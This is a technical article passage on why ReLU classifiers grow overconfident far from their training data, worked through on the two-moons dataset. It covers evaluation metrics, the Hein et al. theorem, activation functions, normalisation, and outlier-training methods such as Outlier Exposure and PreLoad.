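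The mean confidence over rays is a reasonable first summary, but it can rise simply because the low-confidence band takes up a smaller share of the circle. It can also hide a failure. If a remedy lowers confidence to 0.5 in 95% of directions and leaves it at 1 in the rest, the mean is 0.525, close to the 0.5 of a fully uncertain classifier. The highest confidence at each distance reveals this failure, so it is the right worst-case measure for a method that is supposed to be uncertain far from the data. The lowest confidence is much less useful, because a plain network also gives about 0.5 at its decision boundary.

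Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, plot the absolute logit and the confidence against δ for two-dimensional data made of Gaussian clusters. They show the mean over test points with a band of three standard deviations on either side. This works for the logit, but the band is hard to read for confidence, which must lie between 0.5 and 1. If 95% of rays have confidence 1 and 5% have confidence 0.5, the band runs from 0.65 to 1.30. Percentiles avoid this problem because they always stay between 0.5 and 1.

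### The curve of the true class probabilities

The generator determines the correct values of these curves. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2023) works out the true class probabilities of `make_moons`. It studies what happens when people change their features to get a better decision from a classifier, and uses the probabilities to draw new labels for the points that have moved.

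The density of class k at a point x is proportional to the average, over all points a on that class's arc, of

exp(−‖x − a‖² / 2σ²).

Now put x on the ray, x = c + t·v, and write each arc point as a = c + b, so that b is its position relative to the centre. The squared distance becomes

‖x − a‖² = t² − 2t(v·b) + ‖b‖².

The term t² is the same for both classes and drops out when one density is divided by the other. What remains inside the average is exp((t(v·b) − ‖b‖²/2)/σ²). For large t, the arc point with the largest v·b dominates, which is the point that reaches farthest in the direction of the ray. If h₀(v) and h₁(v) are these furthest extents for the upper and the lower moon, then

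log-odds of the upper moon ≈ t·(h₀(v) − h₁(v))/σ²,

up to a constant and a term that grows no faster than log t. The log-odds are what the signed logit gap of a perfect classifier would be.

Straight up, the crown of the upper moon reaches 0.75 above the centre and the tips of the lower moon reach 0.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by σ² = 0.01 gives a log-odds slope of 50 per unit of distance. Evaluating the two densities more closely, with the constant and the logarithm included, gives log-odds of about 84 at t = 2, 231 at t = 5 and 480 at t = 10.

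The table lists the slope for several directions, with angles measured anticlockwise from the horizontal. Rotating a ray by 180 degrees swaps the moons but does not change the size of the slope.

| Direction | Winning moon far away | Slope at σ = 0.1 | Slope at σ = 0.2 | Slope at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | lower | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 45° | lower | 77 | 19 | 4.8 |
| 70° | lower | 15 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
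| 90° (up) | upper | 50 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 135° | upper | 65 | 16 | 4.0 |

The slope passes through zero at about 75.02 degrees, where both moons extend equally far. Rays at multiples of 5 degrees include one almost exactly parallel to the true boundary, so it is better to start the set at an arbitrary angle. The ray at 70 degrees first passes over the upper moon, and the lower moon becomes the more likely class only about six units from the centre. Around that crossing, the true confidence is below 0.99 for only 0.6 units, about the spacing of the samples at that distance if t grows in 10% steps. A plot of confidence could therefore miss most of the dip, whereas a plot of the signed gap shows the change of sign at any spacing.

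By this standard, a network whose gap rises by 5 per unit straight up is severely underconfident at σ = 0.1, because the correct rate is ten times higher. Even at this lower rate, moving one unit is enough to raise its confidence from 0.5 to 0.99. Heavy noise reduces the correct rate, but confidence far from the data should still be close to 1, since at σ = 0.4 the true log-odds ten units above the centre are more than 30.

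The demand for low confidence therefore depends on the assumption that some inputs come from another process, though a tiny share is enough. Suppose one point in a million comes from an unknown background source that spreads points evenly over a square of 100 by 100 units and labels them by coin toss. At σ = 0.1, the moons' density falls below the background's about 0.7 units outside the arcs. Beyond that distance, the correct confidence drops quickly to 0.5 and stays there. A training set of 500 points would almost certainly contain no background points, so even the most careful fit to it could not determine whether the background source exists.

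### From curves to scores

A comparison of many methods needs numbers, and each of the usual ones discards part of the curve.

The limiting confidence is the value that the confidence approaches as t grows, and it can be read from the gap curve. If the gap levels off, the limit is the confidence for that gap, and if the last straight piece has a nonzero slope, the limit is 1. This measure can be too strict on its own. For example, a gap that rises by 0.0005 per unit has a limiting confidence of 1, but if the gap starts at zero, the confidence takes about 9,200 units to reach 0.99.

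The distance at which confidence passes 0.99 shows how soon a classifier becomes confident along a ray, which the limit does not. Confidence can pass 0.99 several times on a ray that crosses a moon, so the distance is better defined as the last t at which the logit gap is 4.6 or less. If confidence never stays above 0.99, the distance is infinite. It is best to report both the median and the smallest distance over rays, since one bad direction may matter more than many good ones.

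The mean maximum confidence is the network's highest class probability, averaged over a set of test inputs, here the points at a fixed distance from the data. With two classes, the ideal value far from the data is 0.5. The average over new points from the moons should be reported too, because a network that has learned nothing also gets 0.5 far from the data.

AUROC is the chance that a random far-away point has lower confidence than a random point from the moons, with ties counted as half. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) applied it to the highest softmax probability and also reported average confidences, to show how misleading that probability is when read in isolation. AUROC can also mislead on its own, because it depends only on how the confidences rank and ignores how high they are. A classifier with a confidence of 0.9999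 on every moon point and 0.999 on every far-away point has a perfect AUROC of 1, even though its confidence is almost as high far from the data as on the moons.

An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, but the score can fall close to 0 on far-away points if the network is more confident about them than about its own training data. If gaps on the moons are around 10 and gaps at t = 100 are in the hundreds, the far-away point gets the higher confidence in almost every comparison. In one of the image tests by Kristiadi and colleagues, with two classes of handwritten digits and noise scaled by 100, an ordinary network scored 0.002. Treating high confidence as the warning sign would turn this score into 0.998, but that rule would accept an unfamiliar point near the class boundary as normal.

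The exact class probabilities would also fail this test. At σ = 0.1, the true log-odds are roughly between 12 and 60 on the arcs, but in the hundreds in most directions at t = 10. Ranking points by these log-odds gives an AUROC of about 0.01. A low AUROC on far-away points therefore shows that a classifier is less cautious there than the test requires, but it is not evidence that the classifier has estimated the class probabilities badly.

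Rounding can also corrupt the ranking. The same table by Kristiadi and colleagues includes temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. With two classes this cannot change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC should be the same with and without it. It is the same on two of their four tasks, but it rises from 0.002 to 0.45 on the digits and falls from 0.015 to 0 on another task. Ties are the likely explanation. On the digits, temperature scaling raised the average confidence from 99.9% to 100.0%, and when more values round to exactly 1, more comparisons are tied and count as half. The resulting 0.45 looks like random guessing, although the true order is almost completely reversed. On the other task, temperature scaling lowered the average confidence, which would break ties.

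*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports the same loss of ranking in image classifiers, even with 32-bit numbers, and recommends using 64-bit logits or scaling the logits down before the softmax. With two classes, ranking by the gap between the two logits is simplest.

### Labelling points as near or far by estimated density

Computing an AUROC requires a rule for which points count as OOD. The rule is obvious for points on a distant circle, but a test that covers the whole plane needs a boundary between in-distribution and OOD points. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a thesis on running such networks on small devices, sets this boundary by estimating the density of the training data. It places a Gaussian on every training point, sums them, and labels a test point OOD if the total is below a chosen quantile.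 Scott's rule, a standard formula, sets the width of the Gaussians from the number of points and dimensions.

The thesis then ranks the test points by mutual information, which measures disagreement among models, and calculates the AUROC against these labels. Each network had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the thesis drew 2,000 plausible sets of weights for it using a slow but accurate sampling method. The AUROC was 0.86 with ReLU units, 0.97 with sine units and 0.48 with sigmoid units. Accuracy on the moons did not predict how the networks behaved outside them. The sigmoid network had the highest accuracy of the ten variants tested, 90.5%, and the sine network had the lowest, 86.1%.

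Such a score is only as meaningful as its labels, which depend heavily on the width of the bumps. In two dimensions, the basic form of Scott's rule gives a width of n^(−1/6), or 0.35 for 500 points. That is more than three times the noise at σ = 0.1 and comparable to the distance from the centre of symmetry, (0.5, 0.25), to either arc. The bumps from both moons therefore overlap in the gap, and the estimated density at the centre is about twice that at the outer tips of the moons. Any threshold that accepts the tips as normal also accepts the empty centre, so a method that correctly reports high uncertainty there would get a lower score. Narrower bumps fix this error, and the width hardly matters for points far from the data.

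The AUROC also depends on the window from which the test points are drawn. Enlarging the window adds only OOD points, most of them far from the data, which raises the AUROC of a method whose uncertainty keeps rising with distance and lowers that of a method that becomes confident again. Two AUROC values are comparable only if they were computed with the same window, bump width and quantile.

On a one-dimensional regression problem, the thesis also tries a score without a threshold, the correlation between the reported epistemic uncertainty and the sparsity of the data. The network with the highest correlation, 0.97, visibly underestimated its uncertainty where there was no data. Its correlation could still be high because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of uncertainty. The thesis adds AUROC as a more practical measure, but the same network still scored 0.91, because AUROC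 depends only on the order of the uncertainty values.

Density labels also equate being far from the data with being impossible to answer, although some distant inputs can be answered. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) examines a function of two inputs that repeats as x² + y² grows. Once a model has found the formula, the training data determines the answer for many distant inputs, because they correspond to inputs inside the training range. These inputs were on average farther from the data than the unanswerable ones (1.16 against 0.82), and an ensemble disagreed more about them. Using greater distance or disagreement to detect unanswerable inputs would therefore tend to select the answerable ones instead. Two moons has no such formula for a model to discover, so a label far from the data can be based only on the nearest data.

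## Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from the data

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each one. Every ray eventually stays in a single region, and from there the logit gap changes by the same amount with every further unit of distance. Unless that amount is zero, the size of the gap grows without limit and the confidence approaches 1.

### One linear function per region

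A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a bias, w·x + b, and outputs max(0, w·x + b). The line w·x + b = 0 divides the plane in two. On one side the unit is off and outputs 0, and on the other it is on and outputs w·x + b. On each side, its output is a linear function of the coordinates plus a constant.

Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and together these lines cut the plane into polygons, some of them unbounded. Inside one polygon no first-layer unit switches, so the second layer's inputs are linear functions plus constants, and any second-layer unit that switches there does so along a straight line. That line usually bends where it enters the next polygon. The same holds for each later layer. The points that share one on-off pattern across all units form a linear region, which Hein and colleagues write as an intersection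 of half-spaces, one per hidden unit. For a network with three hidden layers of 20 units on two moons, each region is the intersection of 60 half-planes.

Within a region each ReLU just multiplies by 1 or 0, so the layers collapse into a single matrix. If W₁ to W₄ are the weight matrices, and D₁ to D₃ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, the logits are

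f(x) = Vx + a, with V = W₄D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

Each row of V contains the slopes of one class's logit. Crossing a border changes some entries of the D matrices, and therefore V and a, but the logits remain continuous. Convolutions, residual connections, average pooling and max pooling are piecewise linear too, so the argument applies to many image networks. It also applies to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of 0.

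### Why a ray settles in one region

Each region is an overlap of half-planes, so it is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Sixty units have at most 2⁶⁰ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite and the ray can change regions only finitely often. The last region it enters extends to infinity. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) calls this an "outer linear region".

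From there on, the signed gap (the logit of class 0 minus that of class 1) along the ray c + t·v is

g = s·t + q, with s = (V₀ − V₁)·v,

where V₀ and V₁ are the two rows of V and q is a constant. The probability of the losing class shrinks roughly like e^(−|s|t).

Ordinary training does nothing to make s small. Suppose the decision boundary passes through (0, 0.75), halfway between the moons, and the network has a confidence of 0.99 at the top of the upper moon, (0, 1). The gap then rises from 0 to 4.6 over a distance of 0.25, an average slope of 18. To level off above the moon, the network would need ReLU units that switch just outside it and cancel that slope. Such units would not reduce the loss, because there is no data there to misclassify. A continued rise even lowers the cross-entropy slightly, since noise puts a few training points beyond the top of the moon and a larger gap reduces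 their loss.

### Theorem 3.1 and its proof

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved this for any number of input dimensions and classes. Suppose a ReLU network has logits Vˡx + aˡ on each linear region Q_l, and no Vˡ contains two identical rows. Then for almost any input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at αx tends to 1 as the factor α grows.

The proof first uses convexity, as above, to show that αx stays in a single region for all large α. Call the rows of that region's matrix v₁ to v_K. The class k whose row has the largest product v_k·x has the fastest-growing logit. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e to the power of that logit gives

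confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k)),

where the sum is over all other classes l. Every (v_l − v_k)·x is negative, so every term in the sum tends to 0 and the confidence tends to 1.

This last step fails if two rows tie for the largest product. Two different rows have the same product with x only if x lies on a particular hyperplane, which is a line through the origin when inputs are two-dimensional. There are finitely many regions and pairs of rows, so the exceptions lie on finitely many lines. These lines have total area zero, which is why the result holds for "almost any" input.

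If the two rows are identical, however, they tie throughout the region, which can be large. Hein and colleagues consider their condition very weak because they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. The easiest way to violate it is for all units in a layer to be off. With one hidden layer, all units are off over a range of far-away directions only if their weight vectors all point into the same half of the plane. For n vectors with random directions, the probability of this is n/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 31% for 5 units and about 1 in 26,000 for 20.

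In small networks, the output sometimes levels off far from the data instead of growing. *Exactness at Inference* trained 15 networks of 4 to 128 units to fit x² from a single input, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. In one network, all the input weights were positive after training, so the output approached a constant as the input became more negative.

### A worked example

Consider a network with three hidden units and the signed gap

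g(x) = 2 ReLU(x₂) − 3 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁) − 0.5.

Points on the diagonal ray (t, t) are 1.41t from the origin. Up to t = 1, only the unit ReLU(x₂) is on, so g = 2t − 0.5. At t = 1, the unit ReLU(x₁ − 1) switches on and subtracts 3(t − 1), so g = 2.5 − t from there on. The unit ReLU(−x₁) stays off along the whole ray.

| t | Signed gap | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |
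| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 |
| 2.5 | 0 | tie | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 10 | −7.5 | 1 | 0.9994 |
| 20 | −17.5 | 1 | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The ray enters its last region at t = 1 and crosses the decision boundary at t = 2.5, so confidence falls steadily from 0.82 to 0.5 between those points. A plot that ended there would wrongly suggest that the network becomes properly uncertain away from its data. Past the boundary, the predicted class changes from 0 to 1, and confidence in the new class passes 0.99 at about t = 7.1. The class can't change again, because the logit follows a straight line in this region and crosses zero only once.

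The slope far out doesn't depend on the biases. At a large distance t, a fixed bias is negligible compared with weighted sums that grow with t, so the slope in direction v equals the signed gap that the same network would have at v with all its biases set to zero. For this network and a ray at angle θ, that is

2 max(0, sin θ) − 3 max(0, cos θ) + max(0, −cos θ).

At 45 degrees this gives −0.71 per unit of distance, which matches the fall of 1 per unit of t. The biases determine where the kinks are, and hence how far out the network becomes confident. But in almost every direction, the class it predicts far from the data depends only on the weights.

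### Directions with equal slopes

The slope is zero in exactly two directions, at about 56.3 degrees and straight down. In the first direction, through the points (2u, 3u), the gap stays at 2.5 once u exceeds 0.5, so the confidence is 0.92 at any greater distance. Straight down from the origin, the gap stays at −0.5 and the confidence at 0.62. The theorem doesn't cover these two rays, but the confidence along them doesn't approach 0.5 either.

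The network does become certain along rays near an exceptional direction, though this may happen only far from the origin. At 55.3 degrees, one degree below the first exception, the slope is only −0.063. The network predicts class 0 until about 40 units from the origin, and its confidence in class 1 passes 0.99 only at about 113 units, so a test that ended at 100 units would miss this.

This network also violates the condition on identical rows. In the strip below the horizontal axis with x₁ between 0 and 1, all three units are off and the gap is −0.5. But scaling a point in the strip by a large enough factor moves it past x₁ = 1, where the gap is 2.5 − 3x₁, and the confidence tends to 1 as the factor grows. A ray from the origin eventually leaves any region of constant width unless it runs along the region. The condition therefore matters only for regions that widen with distance. Rays from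 other starting points can stay in the strip, such as the one straight down from (0.5, 0).

In many applications only some of the inputs grow. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. The date can move years past the training data while the scan remains ordinary. They extend the theorem to this case by treating the fixed inputs as part of the first layer's biases, which leaves a smaller network that takes only the growing inputs. On synthetic and real data they find that the network gets close to the limit within a few years of the last observation, so the result is relevant at finite distances too.

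Their extension also implicitly requires the rows to differ in the growing inputs, not just the fixed ones. In the worked network, moving straight down from (3, 0) increases only the size of x₂. The two rows there differ only in x₁, so the gap stays at −6.5 and the confidence stays at 0.998 instead of tending to 1.

### Why temperature doesn't change the limit

Temperature scaling, usually meant to improve calibration on familiar data, divides the gap s·t + q by a constant T. The slope becomes s/T, which is still not zero, so the confidence still tends to 1.

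At temperature T = 10, the worked network's confidence at t = 10 drops from 0.9994 to 0.68. It reaches 0.99 at about t = 48 instead of 7.1, because the distance beyond the crossing at 2.5 is ten times as long. Confidence near the origin also drops, from 0.82 to 0.54 at t = 1. Keeping confidence below 0.6 out to t = 1,000 would require a temperature of about 2,500, which would lower confidence at t = 1 to 0.5002.

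Any other way of multiplying the logits by a constant has the same limitation. Stronger weight decay usually lowers the slope and longer training usually raises it, but neither changes the limit that the confidence approaches far from the data unless the slope becomes exactly zero. Hein and colleagues add that rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, since the classifier assigns some of its highest confidence to far-away inputs. Dividing the logits by a quantity that grows with distance could change the limit, and averaging over Gaussian-distributed weights has roughly that effect.

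### How soon a network becomes linear

The theorem gives no distance at which this happens, but for a network with one hidden layer, geometry gives a rough estimate. A ray that starts at distance d from a unit's switching line, at an angle φ to the line's perpendicular, meets the line after a distance d/cos φ. A kink far along the ray therefore requires a ray almost parallel to the line, and only about 3% of directions meet the line beyond 10d. Such a kink is also shallow, because the unit's input changes slowly along the ray. A kink at distance t changes the slope by an amount proportional to d/t.

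In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a rate of the same form for infinitely wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in very small steps. Outside the data, the network's slope along a ray from the origin comes within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε.

They also tested ordinary finite networks on simple regression problems, with more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each trained network, they drew 5,000 random directions. Along each direction, they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the training data and extending outward over ten times the data's range. More than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight, although the main text describes this result as "always".

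The results of Xu and colleagues show that most predictions are close to linear over a distance of ten times the range of the data. They conclude that the networks become linear almost immediately outside the data, but their measure doesn't quite show that, because R² over a long distance can be high even if the prediction bends near the start. A prediction that stayed flat for the first 15% of the distance, which is one and a half times the range of the data, and then rose steadily would still have an R² of 0.99. The results also concern regression, so the distances could be different for a classifier trained with cross-entropy on two moons.

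Hein and colleagues measured this more directly for classifiers. They trained networks on four image datasets and multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1 across the datasets, although most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images.

### Other activation functions

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove that a ReLU network of any depth approaches a linear function along every ray. They point out that the proof uses only the shape of the activation for large inputs. It therefore also applies to smooth variants of ReLU such as Swish, which approaches ReLU far from zero.

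GELU is another such function. The output of a single GELU unit grows on one side and vanishes on the other, but a network of them can grow in both directions because the sign of each unit's input weight determines the side on which it grows. *Exactness at Inference* measured a network of 64 GELU units that had learned x² on the interval from −3 to 3. In that network, 34 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, while 30 had negative ones and grew to the left. The network's output rose on both sides, with a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left.

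Tanh and sigmoid units level off in both directions, and Ziyin and colleagues prove that a tanh network approaches a constant along every ray. With one hidden layer the constant is easy to write down. If unit i has input weights wᵢ and contributes aᵢ times its output to the signed gap, the gap tends to

Σ aᵢ · sign(wᵢ·v) + b,

where b is the output bias. Far from the data, the plane divides into wedges, each with its own fixed confidence.

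That confidence can be very high, since a network with a confidence of 0.999 on the moons already has output weights large enough to allow the same confidence far away. The gap can also level off at a value it never had on the training data. In the x² experiment, the highest value in the training interval was 9, and the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A tanh classifier whose confidence is 0.999 at every distance would pass a test that rejects unlimited growth, but it fails to meet the original demand, just as a ReLU network does.

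Some periodic activations are more promising, but only when combined with averaging. Ziyin and colleagues propose the Snake activation, x + sin²(x), to help networks continue repeating patterns. Because Snake contains the term x, a network with one hidden layer of Snake units computes a linear function plus a bounded oscillation. Unless the linear part cancels, the gap still grows without limit, and the network assigns distant points in opposite directions to opposite classes.

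A pure sine activation keeps the logit gap from growing without limit. In a one-layer sine network, the gap is a sum of waves plus a bias, so it can't exceed the sum of the waves' heights plus the bias. But the waves don't shrink with distance from the data, and a single network keeps alternating between confident and uncertain regions.

The advantage of sine units appears when many networks are averaged. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) studies Bayesian neural networks, which start with a probability distribution over the weights, called a prior, and average predictions over the weights that remain plausible given the data. With periodic units and a suitable prior, the model is stationary, meaning that before training its distribution over functions is the same in every part of the plane. Far from the data, its predictions return to their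 values before training, which are close to 0.5 for a symmetric two-class problem. A ReLU prior is not stationary, because its typical functions grow with distance from the origin.

Meronen and colleagues show the difference with networks of 30 hidden units on the banana dataset, a two-class problem with curved clusters in the plane. Their result is consistent with *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, which reports a high two-moons AUROC for averaged sine networks. Radial basis function units need no averaging because their output fades to zero with distance from their fixed centres.

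### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, both computed separately for each input. The squares of the n normalised values then sum to n, however large the original values were. Rashid and colleagues conclude that everything computed from a normalised layer stays bounded, including the logits, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1 as the input moves farther from the data.

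Theorem 3.1 still applies to a ReLU network with batch normalisation. When the trained network makes predictions, batch normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation stored from training, so it is a fixed shift and rescaling, and the network stays piecewise linear.

Layer normalisation bounds the logit gap, but the bound can still allow very high confidence. Suppose the network normalises its last hidden layer of 20 units just before the output. The normalised values form a vector of length √20, or about 4.5, and the logit gap can be as large as this length times the length of the difference between the two classes' output weight vectors. If that difference has length 1.55, the gap can reach 6.9, which gives a confidence of 0.999.

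Adding layer normalisation to the worked network, between the hidden units and the output, stops the confidence from tending to 1 along the ray (t, t). The hidden values there are t, t − 1 and 0, and as t grows, their normalised versions approach 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The signed gap tends to −2.62 and the confidence to 0.93. If further training tripled the output weights and bias, these limits would be −7.9 and 0.9996. The normalised vector has the same length far from the data as on it, so its length no longer indicates distance, and the confidence far along a ray depends only on the ray's direction.

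Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared loss. They prove that one layer normalisation anywhere in such a network keeps the output bounded when averaged over random starting weights. Without it, the average output grows without limit for some training sets. They found the same contrast in networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on three one-dimensional regression problems. Beyond the data, the plain network's output continued in a straight line, while the output of the versions with layer normalisation soon levelled off, wherever the normalisation was placed.

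The size of the bound depends on training, and Ziomek and colleagues also prove that no single bound holds for all the weights that fit the training data equally well. They stress that a bounded prediction can still be wrong. Their networks are fully connected, without residual connections. If a residual connection carries unnormalised values around the normalisation and adds them back later, the logit gap can still grow with distance unless another normalisation follows.

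## Testing methods that train on points outside the data

Ordinary training uses no points far from the moons, so one way to lower confidence there is to add some. The researcher scatters extra points over the plane and trains the classifier to give both classes a probability of 0.5 on them. This can work well where the extra points lie, but farther out, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence still approaches 1 along almost every ray. Preventing that requires changing the classifier itself.

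### Two penalties for confidence

The loss has two parts,

average of −log p(correct class) over the moon points + λ · average penalty over the outside points,

where λ sets the weight of the outside points. Hein and colleagues use the logarithm of the confidence as the penalty and call the method confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA. At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed a similar scheme. For a classifier, Outlier Exposure uses the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which with two classes is −½ log p₀ − ½ log p₁.

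Both penalties are lowest at a confidence of 0.5, but they differ in how strongly they correct higher confidence. At an outside point with confidence p, the CEDA penalty rises at a rate of 1 − p as the logit gap widens, and the Outlier Exposure penalty rises at a rate of p − 0.5. At a confidence of 0.9999, these rates are 0.0001 and 0.4999. As written, the CEDA penalty therefore barely corrects a network that is already almost certain at an outside point, while Outlier Exposure corrects it most strongly there. This difference affects when to add the penalty. Hein and colleagues trained with theirs from the start, while Hendrycks and colleagues mostly added theirs to finished classifiers for a few more epochs.

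The two groups also chose different outside points for training. Hein and colleagues generated noise images, half of them by shuffling the pixels of training images. Hendrycks and colleagues used large collections of real images and text. When they tried images distorted with noise instead, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Two moons has no real outliers, so uniform noise is the natural choice for both methods, which then differ only in the penalty.

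### Searching near each outside point

When inputs have many dimensions, low confidence at the sampled points does not ensure low confidence between them. Hein and colleagues therefore added a search, and called this variant adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET). For each outside point z, ACET searches for the point of highest confidence whose coordinates are all within 0.3 of z's, and penalises the confidence there instead of at z. The search takes 40 small steps, each in a direction that raises the confidence. On three of four image datasets, networks trained with CEDA were still highly confident at such points near noise images, but networks trained with ACET were not.

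The search helps less in the plane. The squares searched around 100 random points in an 8-by-8 box cover about 43% of its area, and a few thousand points without a search would leave hardly any gaps. The search also carries a risk that is negligible for images, where random noise practically never comes close to a training image. If the box surrounds the moons, at least 6% of its area is within 0.3 of an arc. A search that starts from an outside point there can end on a moon and lower the confidence where it should be high.

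### A two-moons example

Uhlemeyer, Lienen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Novelties with Empty Classes*, used two moons as a proof of concept for a method that discovers new classes. They drew 1,000 moon points at σ = 0.1 and 100 outside points uniformly from the square [−4, 4]², and trained a network with four fully connected layers. They applied the Outlier Exposure penalty to the outside points.

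The test data consisted of 750 new moon points and 500 points from three Gaussian clusters, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. A point counted as out-of-distribution if the entropy of its prediction exceeded 80% of the maximum, which with two classes means a confidence below about 0.76.

The outside penalty has the same effect on average as giving each outside point a label by coin toss. This makes it possible to work out the best solution. If p_in and p_out are the densities of the moon points and the outside points, and η is the true probability of class 0 among moon points, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives class 0 the probability

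(p_in · η + λ · p_out / 2) / (p_in + λ · p_out).

In this example, p_out is 1/64 everywhere in the box, and p_in is about 0.64 on the middle of an arc. With λ = 1, the best confidence is 0.99 on the arc and falls to the threshold of 0.76 about 0.27 units from it. If every point has the same weight in the loss, so that λ = 0.1, that distance is 0.35. With either weighting, the ideal classifier would flag the empty centre between the moons, (0.5, 0.25), which is 0.44 from both arcs.

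A real network only approximates this. The box contains one outside point per 0.64 square units, too few to determine the edge of the confident area to within a few tenths of a unit. About four of the 100 outside points will fall on the moons themselves, within 0.2 of an arc, but they do little harm because the surrounding moon points greatly outnumber them.

After flagging the OOD points, Uhlemeyer and colleagues added three empty classes to the network and trained it further. One new loss term lowers the probability of the two original classes on the flagged points. Another multiplies the distance between two flagged points by the probability that the network puts them in the same class, which tends to separate distant points into different classes. The new loss no longer rewards equal probabilities. The finished network is meant to assign a point in one of the three clusters to a new class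 instead of giving an uncertain prediction. If its units are ReLUs, its confidence in one of the five classes will also approach 1 along almost every ray.

### What the sampling box decides

The box determines where training can teach the network to be uncertain. The box [−4, 4]² extends three units to the left of the moons but only two to the right. The three test clusters lie inside it, with centres between 1.1 and 1.5 units from the nearest arc. They are a fair test of whether the network has learned to be uncertain at locations between the outside training points, but they don't test it at points well beyond the box, such as (10, 10).

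Beyond the box, the network extrapolates, and its confidence can become high. For example, the ray that runs left from the origin leaves the box after four units. If training has kept the signed logit gap between −0.2 and 0.2 up to that edge, the confidence there is at most 0.55. But if the gap is a straight line from two units onward, its slope can be as large as 0.2 per unit. At that slope, the confidence reaches about 0.97 at 20 units from the origin and passes 0.99 at about 26. A map that ends at the edge of the box would leave out this rise and show a success.

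A larger box moves the problem farther out but doesn't remove it. With a box ten times as wide and the same tolerance over the same share of the ray, the confidence would pass 0.99 at a distance of at least about 260 units. But if the researcher still used 100 outside points, only one on average would land in the original box, so the network would have almost no outside points near the moons to learn from. Keeping the original density would require 10,000 points.

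Hein and colleagues saw the same limitation in image networks when they multiplied noise images by a growing factor. ACET usually raised the factor at which confidence reached 99.9%, on one dataset from a median of 8.1 to 45.3, but it never removed the effect. This may be tolerable for images, because pixel values have a fixed range, so a box can cover every valid image and anything outside it is easy to reject. The coordinates of two moons have no such range, so the researcher has to choose an arbitrary edge for the box.

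Other ways of making outside points cover even less of the plane. Uhlemeyer and colleagues make them for image data by averaging two training images. The average of two points from the moons lies on the line between them, so these outside points would all stay inside the convex hull of the data, and many would fall on the moons.

### Outlier Exposure on a near and a wide map

Rashid and colleagues trained several classifiers on a synthetic two-class dataset and drew each confidence map at two zoom levels. Near the data, the map for Outlier Exposure looks much as it should, with high confidence on the training points and lower confidence around them, but the zoomed-out view shows high confidence again farther away. A standard network is confident away from the boundary in both views. They don't say which dataset they used, so the maps are evidence about small networks on two-dimensional data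 rather than about two moons in particular.

A common alternative is to give the network a third class, "none of these", and train it to put the outside points there. The third logit is also linear on each region, so far from the data it is the largest only in directions where it grows faster than the other two. A ReLU network can represent a logit that does so in every direction, for example |x₁| + |x₂| times a large enough constant, but training doesn't ensure that it learns one. In one of the image tests by Rashid and colleagues, such a classifier accepted 20% of far-away inputs on average over five runs, with a standard error of 20 points, which is what would result if four runs rejected every such input and one accepted them all.

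### PreLoad and its squared features

Rashid and colleagues make the extra logit grow faster than the others by construction. Their method, PreLoad, takes the outputs h₁, …, h_d of the last hidden layer and computes

extra logit = w₁h₁² + … + w_d h_d² + b,

where every weight w is positive. The other logits remain ordinary weighted sums of the same outputs. Along a ray, the hidden outputs of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to the distance t or stay constant, so the ordinary logits can grow at most like t, while the extra logit grows like t².

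The quadratic term eventually exceeds the linear one, even if its coefficient is small. The table compares an ordinary logit of t with an extra logit of 0.01t², ignoring the other moon's class.

| t | Ordinary logit | Extra logit | Probability of the moon class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 95 | 95 | 90.25 | 0.991 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
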